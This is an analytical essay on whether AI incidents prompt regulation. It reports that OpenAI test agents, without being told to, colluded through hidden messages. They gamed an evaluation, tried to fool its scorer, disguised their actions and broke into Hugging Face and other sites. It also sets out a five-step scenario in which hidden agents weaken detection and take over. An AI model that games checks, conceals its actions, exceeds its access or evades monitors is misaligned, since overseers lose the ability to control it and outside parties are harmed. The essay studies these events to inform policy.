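Another attack cost its victim much less but disrupted daily life far more. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American east coast, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution and paid $4.4 million, far less than hackers took from Binance. Drivers queued for petrol and filled spare containers, and thousands of filling stations ran dry.

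The attack never reached the pipeline's control systems. The hackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 did interfere with the grid itself, but the power came back within hours and few people outside the security profession remember it. Public attention seems to depend more on how long an attack disrupts ordinary life than on how sophisticated it is.

Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US government required pipeline operators to report cyberattacks, and in 2022 Congress passed a law extending reporting duties to other critical infrastructure. The Treasury also imposed sanctions on a cryptocurrency exchange that had helped criminals launder ransoms. President Biden raised the attacks with President Putin in June 2021, because the criminals were thought to be in Russia. These measures focused on the criminals, the companies they might attack and the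 businesses that moved their money. The government did not restrict encryption, even though ransomware works by encrypting a victim's files.

An AI-run attack on a pipeline would probably lead to similar demands. It might be unclear for some time whether AI was involved. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and a month later nobody had publicly confirmed whether the attackers had used AI.

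### When the AI company has the records

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases.

Anthropic had records of what the hackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did, so it did not have to infer AI's contribution as investigators at Binance did. The records included occasions when Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. They were less conclusive about who the hackers were. Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state had sponsored them, but China denied this, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for anyone else to check.

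The campaign met the traceability test better than almost any other misuse incident, but it had little effect on the public. Anthropic did not name the victims, and the campaign caused no queues for petrol. Records this good may also become rarer if more attackers run open models themselves or use illegal resellers, who are unlikely to help the police.

### Tracing a pandemic to AI

An engineered pandemic could kill more people than any cyberattack, and it could also be the hardest form of misuse to trace to AI. Investigators would have to show that someone released the pathogen deliberately, find out who it was, and establish that AI had made a real difference.

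Investigators might fail to establish where an engineered pandemic came from. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. In 1977 an influenza virus spread around the world that was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s. The similarity suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established which.

Even an obvious attack can take years to solve. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to identify its suspect, the army biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who died before trial. A scientific panel later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

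Proving that AI was involved would be even harder, because a pathogen designed with its help may look no different from any other. The best evidence would be the culprit's conversations with a chatbot. But AI companies delete many conversations after a time unless they were flagged as dangerous, and a safety system that failed to stop a dangerous request may also have failed to flag it. The evidence could be scattered among several companies, each of which saw only harmless-looking questions, and a company that found it might be reluctant to disclose it. If the culprit used a privately run model, any records might exist only on the culprit's own computer.

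These difficulties compound. As hypothetical figures, suppose investigators have a 60% chance of showing that the release was deliberate, then a 50% chance of finding the culprit, and then a 30% chance of finding proof that AI helped. Their chance of doing all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%. Even fairly good odds at each stage can leave a poor chance of tracing the pandemic to AI.

The August 2026 framework for judging warning shots similarly concludes that a pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but that people might not attribute it to AI or turn against AI development because of it. A severe pandemic could also keep governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing it. More broadly, the framework concludes that a warning shot that leads to an adequate response may never come, so governments should not wait for one.

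An AI-assisted pandemic could strengthen the case for more AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines AI companies arguing that they must quickly build better AI to defend against pandemics. It also notes that the world did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19, even though many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic.

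In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for research of this kind that the government considered dangerous. The order came five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began and applied to one country, but it did not depend on proof that a laboratory had caused the pandemic. Governments could likewise restrict AI models that give dangerous biological advice without proof that one had caused a pandemic, just as they limited CFCs before they had proof of harm.

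Culprits also leave evidence. After a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police established within a week that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. But OpenAI said that ChatGPT had only given him publicly available information, so it was unclear whether the chatbot had made any difference. A pandemic investigation could leave the same uncertainty about a chatbot's role, even if police had every message.

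### Why people ask for better defences

Governments responded to the autumn attacks mainly by strengthening defences, often with AI. On 6 November Japan announced a package worth 10 billion yen ($63 million), about a hundredth of what the hackers had taken from Binance eight days earlier. It includes a rescue team for companies under attack and a group of experts who will work with AI developers in friendly countries, using AI to counter hackers and find weak points (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). The government will also enter hackers' servers before they strike more often, which has been legal since October. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to join international efforts to identify the attackers (Japan Today, *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*).

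British officials blamed old weaknesses more than AI. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that organisations had tolerated these weaknesses "for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment in resilience (*Cyber chief*). In the United States, the FBI advised organisations to test their networks automatically and set up systems that cut off intruders without waiting for a person. Binance is also spending more on AI that detects attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post.

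None of these measures limits which AI models companies may develop or release. One reason is that whoever pays for better security gets most of the benefit, as with flood defences, whereas a country that restricted AI would lose some of its AI industry to protect everyone a little. Another reason is that people can blame the attacker. They could be angry with North Korea after the Binance theft, and if a hostile state attacked a power grid, voters would probably want better AI than that state has.

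Restrictions can also come too late. The code-hosting site GitHub removed one of the free AI hacking tools on 8 October. By late November, internet scans had found 8,427 exposed copies of its control panel, 90% of which had first appeared after the removal, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Security researchers run some of these copies, but the removal evidently did not stop the tool from spreading.

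The case for better defences is strong, since the NCSC says that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it has seen by following good security practice. Anthropic argued similarly after the 2025 espionage campaign that the abilities that make Claude useful to hackers also make it essential for defence. This may prove right over time, but attackers seem to have the advantage for now. A hacker's AI agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, while a single mistake by a defender's agent could shut down a hospital's computers. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* therefore warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, though it encourages them to use it where they can. If attacks kept getting through despite heavy spending on defence, voters might ask for restrictions on AI instead.

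Defence spending can also add to the danger. After the anthrax letters, the United States increased its civilian biodefence budget several-fold within a year, and many more laboratories began working with dangerous pathogens. The FBI's eventual suspect had worked in a laboratory of this kind.

### Harm profiles

| Harm | Spread | Delay | Harm established? | Cause established? | Actor known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
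| Data breaches in Japan, October 2026 | 2 | 0 | Yes | For some attacks | Mostly not |
| Binance theft, late 2026 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Pandemic started with AI help, a year after the outbreak | 2 | 0 | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps not |

The Binance case's delay score would rise to 1 if the delay were measured from the first fake job interview instead of the theft. Fraud that uses the leaked Japanese data would also score at least 1 for delay, because criminals may wait months before they use the data. The pandemic scores 2 for spread because doctors could test for the disease and list many of the victims.

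The pandemic has the same grades for spread and delay as the contamination from Chernobyl, which soon led to treaties. But the Soviet Union could not deny for long that the radiation came from its reactor. After a pandemic of disputed origin, governments might agree on stricter rules for laboratories that don't cover AI, because nobody had shown that AI was involved.

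## Loss of control, and what governments did after July 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, so this was a loss of control rather than misuse. The break-in is the best available test of whether such events lead governments to act, because it was sudden and the companies soon traced it.

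### The attack on Hugging Face

To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of very hard problems. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone in sealed environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 problems included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up even when a problem looked impossible.

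About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and began to cheat together. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked for the whole test. Their messages show that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Some looked for information about the scorer at Hugging Face, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had found the answers.

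The damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and login credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were, and it reported the attack to the police. On 20 July, after an alarm about a separate intrusion into its own systems, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day.

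The attack scores 0 for both spread and delay, since the main victim was one named company and the harm came to light within days. On 16 July the answers to the three traceability questions were yes, yes and no. By 21 July all three were yes. The public learned this quickly because OpenAI had records of what its agents did and chose to admit its role. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law required the company to do so, because the reporting laws in California and New York apply only to much greater dangers.

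### Similar escapes

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists several cases with targets other than Hugging Face, which came to light over the following weeks. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies, which it blamed on an outside evaluator's misconfiguration. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of its 122 runs. The two organisations probably ran different tests and counted different things, so neither result is a general rate of escape.

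In September independent researchers showed that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using the wiki to share answers. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Later reports added a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site. None of these incidents did significant damage.

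An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The July attack was therefore sudden for the public but not for OpenAI. Like the ozone hole, it revealed a problem that had been building up, though over months rather than years.

### The objection to "rogue" agents

Calling the agents "rogue" can suggest that nobody at OpenAI was to blame. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals, loosened the rules for some of the tests and carried on after several warnings. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff advised that the test could continue. Another alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken over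 an internal service. OpenAI partly fixed the problem and resumed testing on 7 July. On 29 July, 64 days after the first warning, it found the last copy of a model still running.

OpenAI's own account is compatible with most of this. According to that account, the leaders who handled the alert on 5 July did not know about the message board that their colleagues had seen in May. Accident investigators find this kind of communication failure in many industries.

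Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI is responsible, but they go too far in claiming that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but it could not control what the agents were doing from 9 to 13 July because it did not know they were doing it. A company can be to blame for an accident its staff did not intend, as a reactor's operators can be for a meltdown.

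OpenAI is the actor in the harm profile under either description, but the wording matters more for what governments do next. If the main problem is that capable agents escape control, governments might limit what companies may build or demand the power to shut systems down. If the main problem is that managers ignored alarms, inspections, liability and whistleblower protection might help more. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI has since fired three researchers who raised concerns about its internal processes.

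### What Congress did

The attack meets Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and rare, it revealed the possibility of worse harm, and politicians learned of it at about the same time as everyone else. If the theory is right, the attack should have drawn attention quickly and helped existing proposals.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing. This power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because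 the department could hardly have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack it had not noticed. The bill's requirements to report incidents and preserve records would have been more useful.

Another proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was being prepared before the attack. A draft dated 2 June had sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection at the companies that build the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan led in the House, took a similar approach. It would have made large developers publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, but it lost support among Democrats and safety advocates because it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

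On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Eventually 1,386 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter does not mention Hugging Face. It warns that AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

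In August, 30 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions. More than 100 companies signed a non-binding call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and later said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. A pause costs an AI company money, so this was a more substantial response than most of the pledges.

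Attention peaked in September. On the 3rd, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. A week later, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general have also been investigating the incident, and four states (Alabama, California, Florida and Montana) have begun separate inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues. On 12 September, Amodei argued that AI companies must make their models more capable at a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

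Heads of an industry rarely ask for this, but their request did not persuade the politicians who controlled the timetable. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for passing a law before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

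Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were still negotiating a safety bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, but on 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Few voters had ever used Hugging Face, but they see their electricity bills every month.

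It is also unclear how much the attack prompted these talks. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites sources who said the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. This fits Kingdon's view that a personal experience or a symbol can give an issue the same push as a disaster. But the resignation might have attracted less notice without the attack, so it is hard to credit either one alone.

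### The proposals that followed

The bills became more ambitious after the talks stalled. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, and two stronger proposals appeared by early December.

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Let the government order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, original version | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require published safety plans and override some state laws |
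| Ban on superintelligence, September | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Pause advanced development until safety rules exist |
| Kennedy's bill, September | Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that companies control |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Trahan (D) | Create a regulator and use independent evaluators |
| MONITOR Act, December | Schiff (D) | Require a licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the pace of development |

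In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face. Under the act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. This matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July. But most of the act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

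None of these proposals had become law by 4 December, nearly five months after the attack. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and a growing number of proposals, but it lacked the politics. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, although Trump could still veto a bill. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that harms that are easy to see and trace draw attention within days, but much weaker evidence that they also lead to laws.

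The federal government required pipeline operators to report cyberattacks within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, so an inability to act quickly does not alone explain the slow response. The pipeline attack had closed thousands of filling stations, whereas in July nobody ran out of petrol or missed an operation. After the pipeline attack, officials could also use powers they already had.

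### What the White House did

The administration moved further than Congress, though mostly in a direction it had already chosen. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in early May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June Trump ordered agencies to set up a review of the most advanced models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the order made participation voluntary for companies and explicitly ruled out a licensing system. In August the White House decided to keep the details of the review secret.

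On 29 September, the day the Senate talks stalled, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". At the same time, technology executives signed an accord that *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

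These steps looked mostly symbolic at the time, but in early December the force gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim also writes that companies now, in effect, need the administration's approval before they release a model. If so, the government has come close to the licensing that its June order ruled out. It has done so without a new law, so a later president could drop the system as easily as this one introduced it.

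The attack may have sped up this change, but the testing agreements and the June order came before it. The government was also worried about what people could do with the models, and the Commerce Department had already used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. This fits Birkland's account, in which events speed up existing trends more often than they start new ones.

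### Public opinion before and after

In a YouGov poll of 14 September, half of Americans were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", according to 80,000 Hours. When YouGov asked about the same possibility in April 2023, 46% were concerned. The increase is small, and the polls are more than three years apart, so nobody can tell how much of it the attack caused. Unease about AI in daily life was also widespread well before July.

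The attack may therefore have changed what politicians talk about more than what the public fears. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. That is more useful to a legislator than general unease because it concerns a policy. But respondents give up nothing by answering a poll, and one taken after the attack cannot show whether they already held that view.

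### Talks between governments

The attack also came up at the United Nations, where Amodei and Altman told the Security Council on 23 September that AI had become a threat to global security and asked for shared rules. Amodei suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building a global alert system and ways to verify that promises were kept. Altman called on countries to share incident reports quickly. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI.

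The day after the council met, China announced that it had held its first dialogue on AI with the United States. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the Americans had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. Trump was much less enthusiastic in public. He had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he wrote before meeting President Xi that he wanted to leave the matter exactly where it was.

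In November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. Xi had reached a similar understanding with President Biden about the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, so the idea did not come from the attack on Hugging Face. The agreement would not have prevented that attack either, because no army was involved.

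On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This would address the problem revealed in July more directly, but so far it is only a British proposal.

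| Measure | Time after the event | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China notification of AI incidents | 2 months | American proposal | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | 4 months | Agreed in principle, with no explanation of how it would work | No |
| Manchester Compact | 4½ months | British proposal for 2027 | No |
| Convention on notification after Chernobyl | 5 months | In force | Yes |
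| Hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis | 8 months | In force | Yes |

None of the AI measures is binding. The hotline took eight months, and eight months after the attack will be March 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure by that standard. The comparison with Chernobyl is less encouraging, because at the same stage in 1986 experts had already approved a text based on earlier guidelines, and there are no comparable guidelines for AI incidents.

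The American proposal to China also seems to have a narrower purpose than the 1986 convention. The convention requires governments to report civilian nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The proposal covers incidents related to national security, so it might leave out civilian accidents like the one in July.

Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a hospital network in Shanghai. American officials would first have to decide whether a hospital counts as national security. If they kept quiet, China might never find out who the agents belonged to. In 1986 the Soviet Union could not hide a radioactive cloud from Swedish instruments for long. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not tell that the agents that attacked its servers were OpenAI's, even with more than 17,000 recorded events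 from the attack. When other countries can't easily tell that a government has kept quiet, a duty to notify is more valuable but also harder to enforce.

### Three views on warning shots

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people cannot count on a warning before a superintelligence attacks. A system that could defeat humanity would understand that an early, visible attack would provoke a response, so it would behave well until it was sure to win.

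The July agents were not superintelligent, so the attack cannot test this claim directly, but it does show that weaker systems can do serious things in the open. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that a superintelligence would try to avoid giving a suitable warning, but expects incidents with less capable systems to give people a few extra chances before then. It also rejects the idea that the limited damage is reassuring, comparing this to a newly diagnosed cancer patient who takes comfort because the first symptom is only a cough.

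The attack also gave some reason to think that later warnings will be harder to notice. Ajeya Cotra, another of the three outside investigators, had not expected to find agents covering up their misbehaviour in sophisticated ways. In about 7% of the transcripts her team examined, an agent had pretended to do one thing on its computer while doing another (Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and most of these attempts looked like small trials. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been harder to catch if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

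She describes how a hidden group of agents could become a takeover:

1. Agents set up a lasting presence inside an AI company and hide it.
2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to detect them.
3. The company trains more capable models, and the agents draw these into the group.
4. The company hands over more of its own research and operations to AI, until the group controls both.
5. By then governments and armies may depend on the company's systems, which would let the group seize power by force.

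In late August, Cotra expected that the most capable agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months. The later steps are more speculative, since each requires people to keep missing or ignoring what is happening. OpenAI did miss a great deal in July, but it was not looking very hard, and it has promised to use much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. Cotra also felt that the attack was more than halfway to a takeover, taking the cheating she knew of from six months earlier as the starting point. This conveys how alarmed she was, but nobody has a scale for measuring how close an attack is to a takeover.

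*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* warns campaigners against waiting for a disaster to persuade people, because even a clear warning may do little good if people do not already have a way to understand it. The response to the Hugging Face attack largely supports this. Lieu and Moran could introduce a bill within two days partly because organisations that had worried about AI for years were ready to back it. People who already held other views drew different lessons from the attack. Nguyen and colleagues saw a badly run company, and Trump saw no reason for new laws. Delangue saw an argument for open models, because the safety rules of the leading American models had stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, and it had to use a Chinese one.

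But preparation was not enough either. Altman had known the arguments about AI risk for many years, yet he said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". This fits Weber's research, which suggests that people tend to become alarmed through experience rather than descriptions. Preparation probably influences what people conclude from a shock, while the shock makes them care enough to act.

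A more hopeful view is that governments do not need a disaster to make them act, because an AI takeover would kill or disempower their leaders along with everyone else. American and Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war without having lived through one. Leaders may expect to escape the effects of unemployment or pollution, but they would have no such protection from an AI system that nobody controls.

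Events in the months after July partly support this view. Heads of companies that stood to earn billions from faster progress asked governments to help slow it down, even though no one had died. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, and Burnham made a similar appeal. But these statements required little of the people who made them, and self-interest can only motivate leaders who believe in the danger. Trump would be no safer than anyone else after a takeover, but he called the issue a hoax. Johnson worried more about losing to China than about losing control. In the Cold War, both sides had seen photographs of Hiroshima, so leaders may not need a new disaster to understand a nuclear weapon. They have nothing comparable to help them picture an AI takeover.

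### Harm profiles

| Harm and date of grading | Spread | Delay | Harm established? | Cause established? | Actor known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, 21 July 2026 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decisive takeover, while people could still prevent it | 3 | 3 | No | No | Partly |

The grades for the attack do not include the other escapes. Measuring the delay from the first warning inside OpenAI, on 26 May, would raise its grade to 1.

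A takeover scores 3 for spread because it would harm everyone. It also scores 3 for delay. The final seizure of power might take only hours, but on Cotra's account people would see the harm only once they could no longer reverse it. The standard example of a sudden AI catastrophe therefore gets the same grades for spread and delay as climate change and the slow loss of human influence. A failed attempt would get very different grades. It would probably resemble the attack on Hugging Face, with more victims.

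Only a few companies train the most capable models, so governments partly know in advance who might lose control of one, though nobody can say which company would do so first. Governments were in a similar position when they limited CFCs, and they did not have to work out which company's CFCs would do the damage.

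## How the grading can go wrong, and what laws leave out

A grade such as the takeover's 3 for delay rests on judgement, and five errors seem especially likely to mislead.

| Error | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Grading a whole family of harms as one | The description names a technology or topic, and several grades seem defensible | Write one sentence that names the victims and what happens to them; split the harm if two people's grades differ by 2 or more |
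| Treating a harm as slow because nobody measures it | The only evidence of delay is a lack of studies | Ask how soon someone with all the records could have seen it |
| Assuming people will blame AI for a shock | The scenario goes straight from the disaster to a debate about AI | List the rival explanations, and who would hold the evidence against them |
| Assuming blame will lead to restraint | The forecast omits what victims, companies and ministers would ask for | Look up what governments did after the most similar past event |
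| Forgetting that a profile can change | The profile has no date | Grade again after a lawsuit, a new data set or the first named victim |

Suppose someone grades "AI and jobs" by averaging the scores for a mass layoff (1 for spread, 0 for delay) and for job openings that employers never advertise (3 for spread, 2 for delay). The result is 2 for spread and 1 for delay, which describes neither harm.

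A grader can easily mistake a harm that nobody has measured for one that is slow to appear. Researchers took months to report the edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German programming wiki, but anyone who read the wiki's edit history could have seen them at once, so the delay grade is 0. A delay grade of 2 for psychological harm from chatbots may be too high for the same reason, because OpenAI had its users' conversations from the start and might have produced its estimate of users in crisis within months. Counting cases may be enough to reveal an unmeasured harm, without the forecasts that a slow one requires.

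Besides blaming AI too rarely, people can blame it too readily, as some did after the Binance theft. Even correct blame may not lead to restraint. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped over the summer, the White House still favoured self-regulation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, cited the same kind of incident to support mandatory safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. California has not yet made these recommendations law.

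### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, are the clearest example so far of an AI harm whose profile changed. Two former Google employees founded the best-known service, Character.AI, in November 2021. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Critics worried that such services would make people lonely or dependent, but nobody could say which users this had happened to.

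In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbots. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* also describes the case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado. More families sued, and the public now had names, dates, a defendant and saved conversations.

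| Harm and date of grading | Spread | Delay | Harm established? | Cause established? | Actor known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm to chatbot users in general, early 2024 | 3 | 2 | No | No | In total |
| Death of Sewell Setzer III, late 2024 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users in general, late 2026 | 3 | 2 | Partly | No | In total |

The general harm has almost the same profile as before. Legislators responded to the one part of it that became traceable. They acted without a ruling on the cause, because the first cases never reached a verdict. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of them, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

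California's first law on companion chatbots took effect that month, about fourteen months after Garcia sued. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that the law requires operators to say that the chatbot is not human, to have a procedure for users in crisis, and to give minors extra protection, such as regular breaks. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

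The newer laws are stricter. In September California adopted a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can chat and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The law also requires independent audits and lets a child "who suffers an actual harm" sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In October New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children. These include flattery, encouraging secrecy and posing as a real person with feelings, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

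A few traceable deaths led to New York's ban, but it also covers part of a slower harm, since flattery may make millions of children slightly more dependent without putting any of them in hospital. Adults have gained much less, because they benefit from crisis procedures but have no comparable protection against gradually withdrawing from their friends.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the lawsuits against it may be only part of the cause. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It had also lost its founders to Google in 2024, struggled to make money, competed with much larger companies, and barred minors from open-ended chats in 2025. The bankruptcy came too late to explain most of the new rules, but it shows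 a limit of traceability, because a victim who can prove which company was responsible may still find that the company cannot pay.

### The same harm, all at once or over ten years

Laws on catastrophic AI risk often cover only harm that happens all at once. Suppose that AI agents escape their developer's control and spread through hospital computers. They might cause 60 deaths and $1.2 billion of damage in a single afternoon. Or they might cause the same total harm over ten years, through separate failures that kill six patients and do $120 million of damage each year.

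| Rule | What counts | In one afternoon | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Over 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Yes, by cost | Probably, by cost |
| SB 53 as adopted, September 2025 | Over 50 people or over $1 billion, from a single incident | Yes | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | 100 people or $1 billion | Yes, by cost | Probably, by cost |
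| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Over 50 people or over $1 billion, from a single incident | Yes | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Any death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment, among other things | Yes | Yes, for each death that someone connects to AI |
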